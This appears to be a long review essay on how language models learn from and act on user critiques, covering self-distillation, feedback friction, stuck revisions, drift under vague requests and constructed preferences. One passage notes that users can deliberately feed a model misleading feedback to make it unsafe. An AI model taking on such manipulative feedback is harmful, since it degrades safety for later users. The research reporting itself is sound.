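The comma gets the worst score because the answer should have stopped there. By the time the model reaches "is", it has already broken the rule, so the complaint makes little difference to how the sentence continues. Training lowers the probability of the comma, which makes the model more likely to end its answer after "YES". This doesn't require the user to identify the comma or anyone to write a better answer.

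We can derive this rule from the aim of making the model behave as if it had already seen the reply. At each position, write p(v) for the model's probability of a possible next token v, and q(v) for its probability with the reply in view. The distance between the two is

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

1. Hold q fixed and change the model slightly, so that each p(v) changes by dp(v). The distance then changes by Σ dp(v) log[p(v)/q(v)] + Σ dp(v).
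2. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and the second sum disappears.
3. The logarithm in the first sum is the token's score with the sign reversed. The change in distance is therefore −Σ dp(v) A(v).
4. To reduce the distance, training should shift probability from tokens with low scores to tokens with high ones.

The full sum covers every token the model could have written. Suppose the probability of stopping after "YES" rises from 0.35 to 0.95 when the complaint is included in the context. Stopping then scores +1.0, so training makes it more likely. To save computation, the researchers score only the tokens in the actual answer, which gives the same result on average if the model being trained wrote that answer.

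Kleine Buening and colleagues also relate the scores to what the user wants. They assume that users choose replies according to a hidden reward, and that a model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it reads a reply. Under these assumptions, which they call idealised, the average score of a whole answer equals its hidden reward minus a correction term. The correction also depends on the answer, so a higher average score doesn't guarantee a higher reward.

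The main test used four small open models trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a standard set, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding questions. The two Olmo models improved only slightly.

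Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in these conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of the answers came from older models, and users had often complained about the answers. With self-distillation, a model can learn from a bad answer by making its faulty parts less likely.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations, most of which probably contained little feedback. Its AlpacaEval result still rose to 50.7%, while its performance on difficult questions fell slightly. When a user moves on to something unrelated, such as asking for 27 × 4 after receiving an email draft, the scores are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

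The gains from real conversations are small, and the method may miss information. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) also found only modest improvements from this kind of self-distillation in AI agents, and proposed training the model to predict the feedback as well.

### Writing the lesson down first

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the model the user's whole reply and let it work out what to change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, first turn the reply into an explicit hint. Their system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an AI agent that does tasks on a person's own computer. It uses each reply in two ways:

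- **A verdict.** A second model votes several times on whether the reply shows that the last action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority becomes a reward for the whole answer.
- **A hint.** If the reply contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model condenses it into a short instruction. The system then scores each token with the hint in view, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the raw reply.

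A reply such as "Thanks, looks good" gives a verdict but no hint, so verdicts are more common than hints. Hints carry more information, and the system trains on the sum of the two.

A vague or mistaken hint can badly distort the model's probabilities. The system writes several hints and picks the one under which the model's most likely next tokens overlap most with its most likely tokens before the hint was added. This keeps training stable, but it could favour hints that ask for only a small change.

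The researchers tested the system with a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher. The student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-generated, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the model's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row.

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
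|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores memories as text | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone was by far the slowest, although each hint contains more information than a verdict. When each user had a separate model, training was no faster than storing memories, which doesn't change the model's weights. Training did better when the three users shared a model, perhaps because their preferences were related. The tests for success were also simple. The student's answers passed if they had no bold text, numbered lists or similar formatting, and the assistant's passed if they were at least 100 tokens long.

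### Matching the critique to the steps of the answer

Someone who dislikes a draft can criticise it or provide a good example. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares these two kinds of help in training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems.

In one version, the model scored its old answer while seeing a correct reference solution. In another, it saw a critique in which a larger model copied the correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there. A third version used only a reward for whether the final answer was right. The researchers then had each trained model attempt each of 30 new problems 12 times.

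| Training signal | Average accuracy | Problems where the most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Critique matched to the steps | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The scores of individual tokens suggest why the critique worked best. A reference solution may use different notation or take another route, so the model gave low scores even to correct steps that the reference phrased differently. When the model was given the critique, its low scores clustered around the mistake.

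The exact form of the critique made a big difference. When the critique quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the model tended to copy the error and gave it a high score. When the critique consisted only of "this step is correct", without repeating the step, the model drifted towards other wordings and gave the correct step a low score.

The study is small. The difference in the last column between the critique and the reference solution is only four problems, and the researchers reported each method's best result on each measure during training. The critic also had the reference solution to work from, while a person who says "not quite" has none. For essays and posters, the result suggests that a finished example may teach a model to copy its incidental features, whereas a remark about one paragraph leaves the rest alone. Nobody has tested this outside mathematics.

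### When the critique is wrong, personal or out of date

All these methods treat the user's reaction as a guide to better answers. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when that reaction is misleading. In 127 runs lasting from two weeks to a year, small models did 30 simulated tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded.

In an online shopping test, a separate program interpreted the user's reaction to each purchase. One version misclassified polite remarks from disappointed users as satisfaction, and performance collapsed in three of its five runs after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs performed nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes for two weeks, then declined gradually because clear verdicts were scarce.

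Interpreting users' reactions more accurately didn't help when the users themselves were mistaken. In a customer service test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The program interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for.

To deal with bad feedback, Jin and colleagues discard a rewrite if their reward model scores it lower than the original answer, and then remove other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, user-guided rewrites improved the overall score by only 2.5 points, instead of more than 20. The reward model takes the persona into account, so an unusual preference can survive if it has appeared before, but one that the user is expressing for the first time may look like a bad critique.

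Users can also mislead a model on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to make the model unsafe. They suggest that the prompt containing the user's reply could also include principles for interpreting feedback, but they haven't tested this.

A critique may also reflect a preference that other people don't share. Among 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred detailed ones. A shared model that learned "shorter" as a general rule would suit the smaller group. Personas are one solution, and training a separate model for each person is another. With simulated users, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a model trained for one person beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 replies.

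Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, instead divide each reply into parts and ask how each part relates to the original request:

| Part of the reply | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Every good answer must satisfy it | Correcting a factual error | Trains the model to do this by default |
| Only some good answers satisfy it | Asking for a kitchen analogy | Trains a second component to suggest it where it fits |
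| It is unclear, unrelated or conflicts with the request | Asking for a poem instead | Learns nothing from it |

The default training uses Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, but includes only the first kind of feedback and penalises other changes in behaviour. "Shorter" would belong in the first row if the user had asked for 100 words and received 200, and usually in the second if they hadn't mentioned length. The second component receives the task and the draft answer but no separate record of who is asking, so it could suggest one person's favourite kind of analogy to someone else with a similar question.

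People also change their minds. Suppose someone asks for a casual email, gets one, and then decides it should be formal. Self-distillation would give the casual words low scores, even though the person had asked for them, because it scores the first draft as if the later message had been available from the start.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a lasting change. After 250 replies, their simulated user switched from wanting concise, casual answers to wanting detailed, professional ones, and the model soon adapted. But this user kept asking for the new style, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone changes their mind about a single email. Li and colleagues' rule would ignore the request for formality because it conflicts with the original one. That is sensible if the change applies only to that email, but if the person now wants all their emails to be formal, the rule discards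 the first evidence of it.

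## Whether the next draft acts on the critique

Suppose a client tells a designer that the band's name on a poster is too small, and the name is the same size in the next draft. The designer may have misunderstood, or may have understood and changed something else instead. A clearer critique would help only if the designer had misunderstood.

Most experiments don't separate misreading a critique from failing to carry it out. In Scheurer and colleagues' study, for example, the revisions often left the critic's main complaint unfixed, but that result doesn't show how often the model had misread the critique. To measure how well models carry out critiques, researchers need critiques that require no interpretation.

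### Critiques that can't be misread

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether models act on feedback. Models such as Claude 3.7 answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had been given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The models had up to ten attempts per question, but every model's accuracy levelled off below what it would have reached by using all the feedback. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15% to 25% short of that level.

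Another model classified the questions that Claude never got right by cause. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to *feedback friction*, the researchers' term for failing to use clear and accurate feedback. But on two of the four tasks, it attributed at least a quarter to the feedback itself, so some doubt remained about the cause.

On multiple-choice questions, models often repeated the same one or two wrong answers. It helped to have the model write 25 answers and discard any it had already tried, but this didn't close the gap. The first version of *Feedback Friction* found no link between a model's confidence and its resistance to correction. The published version measures confidence by how much a model's answers vary in meaning, and finds that models resist correction more when they are confident.

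Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, replaced the critic with a program. They used three kinds of writing task:

- **Exact length:** write a text with an exact number of words that includes three to five given words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** use certain words, in some tasks at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- **Compositional:** write a set number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping every sentence within a range of lengths.

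After each draft, the program lists everything that is still wrong, including the current and required word counts, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. Because the same program decides whether the draft passes, the critique is always correct and complete, so any remaining failure comes from the model's revision.

The researchers gave 19 models 480 tasks of each kind, with up to eight revisions per task. The table shows how often seven of them had succeeded by the first draft and by the last revision.

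| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% → 100% | 72% → 100% | 97% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% → 99% | 53% → 99% | 99% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7% → 96% | 51% → 82% | 97% → 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% → 70% | 45% → 55% | 77% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% → 79% | 33% → 51% | 71% → 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1% → 30% | 25% → 40% | 75% → 98% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% → 2% | 23% → 24% | 26% → 27% |

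Final success, averaged over the three kinds of task, ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The strongest models can evidently act on this kind of critique, but they often need more than one revision. GPT-5.6 Sol got the length right in 32% of cases after one revision and 96% after four.

Size is a poor guide to how well the other models revise. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did as well as or better than four of the seven models accessed through online services. Its advantage didn't come from better first drafts, since it succeeded 85.4% of the time when revising drafts by GLM-4 9B, another small model, while GLM-4 9B succeeded with the same drafts 8.3% of the time.

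### How revisions get stuck

A little arithmetic shows how a model can receive perfect feedback every round and never reach the target. Suppose a draft is d words too long and the model makes a fraction k of the change requested. The next draft is then too long by

d′ = (1 − k)d

If the draft starts 20 words too long, a model with k = 1 fixes it immediately. With k = 0.5, the error shrinks to 10 and then 5. With k = 0, it stays at 20. With k = 2, the model cuts 40 words, then adds 40, and keeps alternating.

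No single value of k describes real models, which each have their own tendencies. Jiang, Liu and colleagues measured these by keeping a draft fixed and changing only the number of words the model was asked to add or remove. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged when asked for anything between cutting ten words and adding twenty. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much and add too little. Larger Qwen3 models weren't consistently more accurate. A model's tendencies on one set of texts also appeared on another, so they weren't a product of particular drafts.

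An exact copy of an earlier draft appeared in 84.8% of failed runs on exact-length tasks, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks. Between about half and 71% of failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row. Among exact-length runs that hadn't succeeded after four revisions, those with only repeated drafts so far had about 95% lower odds of later success than those with no repeats, after controlling for differences such as how far the draft was from the target. This is a correlation, and repetition may just be more common on the tasks that are hardest for a model.

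Allowing more revisions rarely helps. When the researchers extended 144 failed runs to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

Old drafts in the conversation may be part of the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that failed attempts pull later ones towards the same errors. The model GPT-OSS-20B gradually became less accurate when it repeatedly refined its own solutions, but accuracy rose steadily when the most common answer from independent attempts was used instead.

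Frustrated chatbot users often restart the chat, which removes the old drafts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested a similar approach on exact-length tasks where a model had begun repeating itself, deleting the earlier conversation but keeping the task, the current draft and the list of faults. Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next round, but their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. With other models and tasks, deleting the history sometimes made the repetition harder to escape. Restarting is reasonable to try, but the new draft is often still wrong.

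### Acting on all of the feedback, some of it or none

People who critique a draft often name several faults, and a revision can fix one while ignoring the others. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, examined this in programming, following instructions, specialist reasoning and other tasks. Seq@K is the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after every failure. For N tasks,

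Seq@K = (1/N) Σ P(at least one of the K attempts at task i succeeds)

An older measure, Pass@K, has the same formula, but the model starts afresh each time, without seeing its earlier attempts or any feedback. Comparing the two shows how much a model gains from revising. These are the results for five attempts at 40 programming tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Fresh attempts | Told only that the code failed | Shown which tests failed |
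|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

Without feedback, the models look similar and Gemini looks the weakest, but their results differ widely once they receive feedback. In 26 other pairings of a model with a set of tasks, the gain from extra fresh attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback (−0.08), so a model that is good at producing drafts may be bad at revising them.

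On the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions and 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's were identical to the code that had just failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code.

In one case, a model identified a fault but didn't fix it. The task didn't name the function that the tests would call, but the feedback did. Qwen3 Coder Flash used a different name in its first attempt, then submitted the same code twice more. On its fourth attempt, it noted the mismatch and called it "a copy-paste error", but kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a similar mistake at first, but renamed the function on its second attempt and passed.

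Other revisions change the wrong thing. In one task, the assistant had to advise on side jobs and decline unrelated questions. GPT-5.2 answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant and received feedback that it should have declined. In every revision, GPT-5.2 gave the same argument and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions.

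Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback on the previous attempts. Of these revisions, 22% acted on none of the feedback, 34% on some of it and 44% on all of it. Those that acted on none almost never passed, and those that addressed more of the feedback passed more often. A second model classified 80% of a sample the same way, so the percentages are approximate.

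Even revisions that addressed everything in the critique often failed, because they broke a requirement that the previous draft had met. This happened mostly in tasks with many requirements. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast according to 18 rules. Its first draft broke rules 4, 8, 11 and 16, and its fourth broke only rule 4. The fifth draft fixed that but broke rule 11 again. Similarly, a designer might enlarge the band's name and push the date off the poster. Repeating the requirements a draft already meets when making a new complaint may help, although Yen and colleagues didn't test this.

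### Faults a model can't find alone

"Not quite" gives the model nothing specific to act on, so it has to find the fault itself. Whether it can do so depends on the task. Being told only that its code had failed helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 considerably, probably because it could work out why. In specialist reasoning tasks, the same kind of feedback was useless. Yen and colleagues measured what share of the requirements missed in the first attempt five models met in their best attempt:

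| What the model received after a failure | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it started afresh | 36.5% |
| Only the news that it had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model without the marking criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model with the marking criteria | 73.8% |

Even a detailed critique was no better than none if it came from someone who didn't know the criteria. With a poster, the client is the one who knows the criteria, even if they can't list them.

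*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tests more directly what a user's remark adds. The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a model write four faulty versions of each by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out an essential detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a piece of logic. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised each of the 2,000 faulty answers twice, once with a simulated user's remark about the fault and once without. They did the same for 1,000 answers that real users had criticised.

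| Share of faults fixed | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted faults, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

The large model could find most planted faults by itself, so the remark mainly helped with the few it would have missed. Real complaints were harder to resolve, and the remark helped the large model much more with them. These remarks usually explained how to fix the fault. When the simulated user only described the problem, as in "I think you mixed up cause and effect", the large model gained about 6 points over no feedback and the small one gained about 17. A bare "Nope" still added about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

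These fixing rates cast doubt on the stronger model's judgment that the large model's revisions were better without feedback. The researchers therefore checked the judge's choices in cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault. The judge chose the fixed answer in 55% of these cases for planted faults, but in only 34% for real complaints. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which seem to have influenced its choices more than the correction did.

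A further test suggests that models have more trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves. The large model compared pairs of the small model's answers in which only one had the fault fixed. It chose the fixed one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix that fault unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed the remark. Systems that write several revisions and let a model choose between them may therefore discard the one that acted on the user's critique. It would be safer to check whether each revision addresses the complaint before asking which one is better.

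### "Improve", "make it better" and "refine"

Users who don't know what is wrong with a draft may keep asking for a better one. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) automated such requests to four models, with 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and mathematics. After the first answer, a program repeated one instruction 11 times. In some conversations the instruction was vague ("improve it", "make it better" or "refine it"). In others it gave a direction, such as making an idea more practical or code easier to read.

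The researchers tracked *drift*, the distance in meaning between the current answer and the first one:

drift = 1 − similarity(first answer, current answer)

They also recorded how much longer each answer was than the first and what share of its short phrases was new. The problems varied by task.

**Ideas drifted or became repetitive.** By the twelfth turn, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 8B's phrases were new, whatever the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 kept producing new phrases but sometimes strayed from the subject. When asked to make an idea about ocean currents "more novel and surprising", it went from swarms of tiny sensors to quantum-entangled organisms by the third turn, and ended by describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Another model's score for originality rose from 6 to 9 out of 10, while its score for feasibility fell from 5 to 1. A specific instruction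 can improve the quality it names while making others worse. Asking for practicality worked better, and by the eighth turn Claude's ideas scored close to the maximum for clarity and feasibility.

When told to "make it better" or "refine it", Claude ended up with programs about 44 times as long as its first versions, compared with 24 times for "improve it". Specific instructions to make the code faster or more readable made it only 10 to 14 times as long. The strongest models did best on their first attempt, when up to 90% of their programs passed the tests, but pass rates often fell close to zero by the fourth turn.

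On mathematics problems, progress usually stalled and models tended to keep the same line of reasoning, but "elaborate on each step" eventually produced many more correct answers. The choice between vague words also mattered. After 12 turns, Llama 3.1 8B had the right answer to about 82% of the problems with "elaborate", 44% with "make it better", 34% with "improve" and at most 16% with "refine". "Refine" also led all four models to write the fewest new phrases in the tasks about ideas.

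The gains in mathematics are surprisingly large for a model as small as Llama, which got only 7% right on its first attempt. The Gemini model that marked the answers gave Llama's reasoning at the last turn an average of 3.7 out of 10, so it probably accepted some answers that were poorly reasoned.

The set-up also makes repeated revision look worse than it has to. From the second turn on, the models received only their last answer and the instruction, not the original task. A model without the specification can easily write a program that fails its tests. The paper also gives two quite different versions of the vague instructions, one telling the model that its work "can be better" and the other that it "is good".

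A vague request can make a model abandon a correct answer. In one mathematics problem, Claude first found the right answer on the third turn and kept it until the sixth. The program kept sending requests for improvements, and Claude returned to a wrong answer for the remaining six turns. Models may also rewrite text when nobody has pointed out a fault. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes GPT-4o repeatedly improving the instructions for its own behaviour. The length stayed fairly stable, but about 30% of the distinct words were new in every round.

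Such rewriting also makes the next "not quite" harder to interpret, because the person could be reacting to any of the changes.

### Critiques about taste

Most of these experiments use tasks with checkable answers, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether a revision had worked. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues chose such tasks because they didn't trust a language model to judge subjective ones. The program in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* can check whether a text has exactly 120 words, but not whether some of those words are padding.

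The comparison of revisions with and without feedback deliberately excluded matters of taste. For example, if someone asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, the researchers left out the remark because it wouldn't apply to everyone who asks for pasta. This filter removed about half of the real feedback. For the rest, a person's judgements of whether a revision had fixed the complaint agreed only weakly with the automatic ones, so the figures for real complaints are rough.

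The researchers also tried planting faults in creative writing. When people checked a sample, they found about 41% of the altered texts still acceptable, compared with under 2% for the difficult questions. A story may still work after a change that would ruin an explanation of inflation, such as reversing a cause and its effect.

These results don't show how often models would act on the critique that a poster "looks cheap", because nobody can list everything that is still wrong with the poster. The strongest models' near-perfect scores on word counts may not carry over, since counting doesn't help a model judge how a poster looks. But the poster might be easier to get right in one respect, because many different versions could satisfy the client, while only one word count is correct.

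A system could at least tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking the client whether each new draft makes the change they asked for and whether it is closer to what they want. If the client answers no to the first question, the system has misread the critique or failed to carry it out. If they answer yes to the first and no to the second, the system has made the requested change but misunderstood why the client asked for it.

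## Goals that take shape while the drafts are being made

Sometimes a designer makes exactly the change a client asked for, and the client still isn't satisfied. The designer may have misunderstood the reason for the request, or the client may not have had a settled reason. Most methods for learning from critiques assume that the weights in the client's utility function exist before the first draft.

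Suppose a designer asks three clients what tone they want for a concert poster. The first wants it to be solemn but hasn't said so, so the goal is *unspoken*. The second has no answer but would know a solemn poster was right if they saw one, so the goal is *unrecognised*. The third has no preference and will come to want whichever tone the work leads to, so the goal is *constructed*.

| Goal | Reply to "what tone do you want?" | Reaction to a solemn poster and a playful one |
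|---|---|---|
| Unspoken | "Solemn" | Picks the solemn one |
| Unrecognised | "Not sure" | Picks the solemn one |
| Constructed | "Not sure", or an answer made up on the spot | Picks either, and might have picked the other on a different day |

From a single conversation, the designer can't tell an unrecognised goal from a constructed one. (Other requirements, such as the printer's margins, are in the project's files and not in the client's head, so the designer has to look them up.)

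### Preferences that depend on the question

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews two decades of experiments on how people form preferences. He considers three possibilities. People may perceive their own values imperfectly, know them directly, or make them up when asked about them. He compares the third to a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence favours this view when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

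Some of that evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets in 1973. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average.

People chose the two bets about equally often. But when asked the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. Slovic's explanation is that people choose mainly by the chance of winning, but set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards.

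The way a question about road safety was asked also affected which programme people preferred. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives.

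A client's answers about a poster might also depend on the question. If the client chooses between a version with a bigger band name and one with more concert dates, the choice could suggest that the name matters most. The same client could seem to care much less about the name when asked how many dates they would give up to make it bigger. No single set of weights would then fit both answers, and a system that combines choices, ratings and edits would be averaging over different preferences.

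Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals, for example by raising the stakes, and mostly failed. Two later studies succeeded, using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A client who commissions one poster gets very little practice of this kind. People can evidently become consistent, but these studies don't show whether they discovered a preference they had all along or learned to behave as if they had one.

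### How a draft changes the brief

Research on designers describes goals changing for a different reason, which is that designers find new ones through the work itself. Schön (1983), in *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, follows a lesson at an architecture school. A student he calls Petra is designing an elementary school on a slope and can't make the building fit the contours. She says of a shape that looks wrong, "it's very hard to get down to the reason". It is also hard to find the reason behind a critique like "not quite".

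Petra's teacher, Quist, lays tracing paper over her sketches and draws while he talks. He sets her three L-shaped classrooms into the slope like steps. The ground drops 15 feet, so each step is about five feet, roughly the height of a tall child, and Quist sees that the gaps could become nooks for the pupils. Nobody had asked for nooks, and he wouldn't have thought of them if the drop had been much larger or smaller. A gallery that Petra had planned as a simple passage also becomes the centre of the design.

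Schön calls these unplanned effects "back-talk". When Bennett interviewed him for *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (1996), Schön said he thought back-talk was more than feedback. Feedback helps someone steer towards a goal they already have, while back-talk can show them that they have misunderstood what they are making. His example was Scotch tape, which 3M first sold for mending books. Customers used it to wrap parcels and put up their hair, and 3M developed new products from these uses.

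Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, observed goals changing in a more controlled setting. They gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train while thinking aloud. In the 26th minute, one designer considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He asked how the train's toilets worked, learned that they emptied onto the rails, and was so shocked that he decided to change that too. Five design teachers gave his design the highest score for creativity.

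Dorst and Cross conclude that designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than defining the problem first, and call this *co-evolution*. A partial understanding of the problem suggests a partial solution, which changes the designers' view of the problem, and so on until the two match. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that co-evolution also happens regularly in design teams. Researchers use the term for several distinct ideas, according to *The Evolution of "Co-evolution" (Part I)*.

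Designers can believe an idea is their own when the brief has led them to it. In the train study, all nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately and considered the idea original, as did all 21 students who had worked on the same task in an earlier study. The information they received mentioned in several places that newspapers were a nuisance, and that they made up 40% of the contents of the bins.

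### Why a contrasting draft can work when a question fails

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks a chatbot for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal, and the person wonders whether it could have a unique tone. When the chatbot asks what kind, they aren't sure. The next draft is too emotional, and a toned-down version feels too distant. After several more turns, the person realises that they want an essay that reveals a lot about them but shows little emotion.

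Bayes' rule explains why the question achieved nothing. Suppose the person would prefer either a restrained tone or an intimate one, with equal probability, and would answer "not sure" nine times out of ten in either case. The answer leaves the probabilities at 50–50. Now suppose the system shows them an intimate draft. People who would prefer restraint say "too much" 80% of the time, and people who would prefer intimacy say it 20% of the time. Hearing "too much" raises the probability of restraint to 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

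The drafts also helped the person distinguish intimacy from intensity. The emotional draft had both, and the toned-down version had neither. After rejecting both drafts, the person could work out that they wanted one quality without the other, which would have been hard to say if asked about "tone".

A direct question can even do harm if the person feels obliged to answer. Viappiani and colleagues return to the student who wants an unfurnished place to live. If a program asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment, she may say "an apartment" because apartments are usually unfurnished. She may then never find the studio that would suit her best.

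### Training a model to help people discover what they want

DiscoverLLM trains language models with simulated users who can't state all their requirements at the start. To create such a user, a language model takes an existing story, article or drawing and lists the specific requirements it meets. It then writes gradually more general versions of these and arranges them all in trees. For example, "includes an animal" might branch into "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and "the pet is indoors". Each user has about 27 requirements in five or six trees, and at first knows only a few of the most general ones.

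A wish comes within reach once the user has discovered the more general wish above it. If Iₜ is the set of wishes discovered by turn t, the wishes within reach are

R(Iₜ) = {v : parent(v) ∈ Iₜ and v ∉ Iₜ}

and the rule for discovering them is

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {v ∈ R(Iₜ) : the reply includes v or raises it directly}

A user who can't yet name the type of pet they want can discover that they want a cat by reading a story about one or being asked "Would you like a cat?", but not by being asked "What type of pet?"

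Near misses also count, with each related alternative, such as a dog when the hidden wish is a cat, adding 0.25 to a reply's score. Each wish has a random threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. A reply with a dog and a rabbit scores 0.5, which falls short but lowers the threshold to 0.1. If the next reply has a hamster, it scores 0.25, and the wish becomes "emerging". The user can now hint at the wish, perhaps by asking for a more domestic animal, but can't ask for a cat until the threshold is crossed again.

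The reward for a reply is the number of wishes it uncovers, minus a penalty for length:

reward = |Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ| − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1)

A 650-token reply that uncovers two wishes scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. A reply that only polishes the same draft, without uncovering any, scores nothing, however good the polish is.

Kim and colleagues used this reward to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on simulated conversations that kept the better of two replies at each turn. They then trained Qwen directly in conversation with the simulated users. The table shows Qwen's discovery scores after five turns. A score of 100 would mean uncovering every wish that some models found and others missed.

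| Task | Untrained | Untrained, with instructions to help users explore | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.7 |

The finished work improved less. The trained model met between 34% and 39% of the most specific wishes, only two or three percentage points more than the model with instructions. Llama improved on stories and drawings but not on technical writing, where articles share conventions that leave less to explore.

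In 91% of three-turn stretches of creative writing, the untrained Qwen model offered a single version every turn. In one conversation about a story in which a fugitive turns out to be the head of a company, the user was vaguely unhappy with the setting and the technology, and the untrained model kept changing small details. The trained model offered three different directions, and the user discovered that they wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology. Constant exploration didn't work either. A version of Qwen that had only imitated the good conversations offered options or asked questions throughout 43% of three-turn stretches, but its discovery score for stories was no better than the untrained model's. Users discover some of what they want only after the model has settled on an option and refined it.

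CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, uncovered slightly fewer wishes on all three tasks than Llama without that training. The test's design partly explains this result, because the simulated users can't answer open questions about wishes they haven't discovered. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with other language models playing the users, and DiscoverLLM still did best, but those users couldn't answer such questions either.

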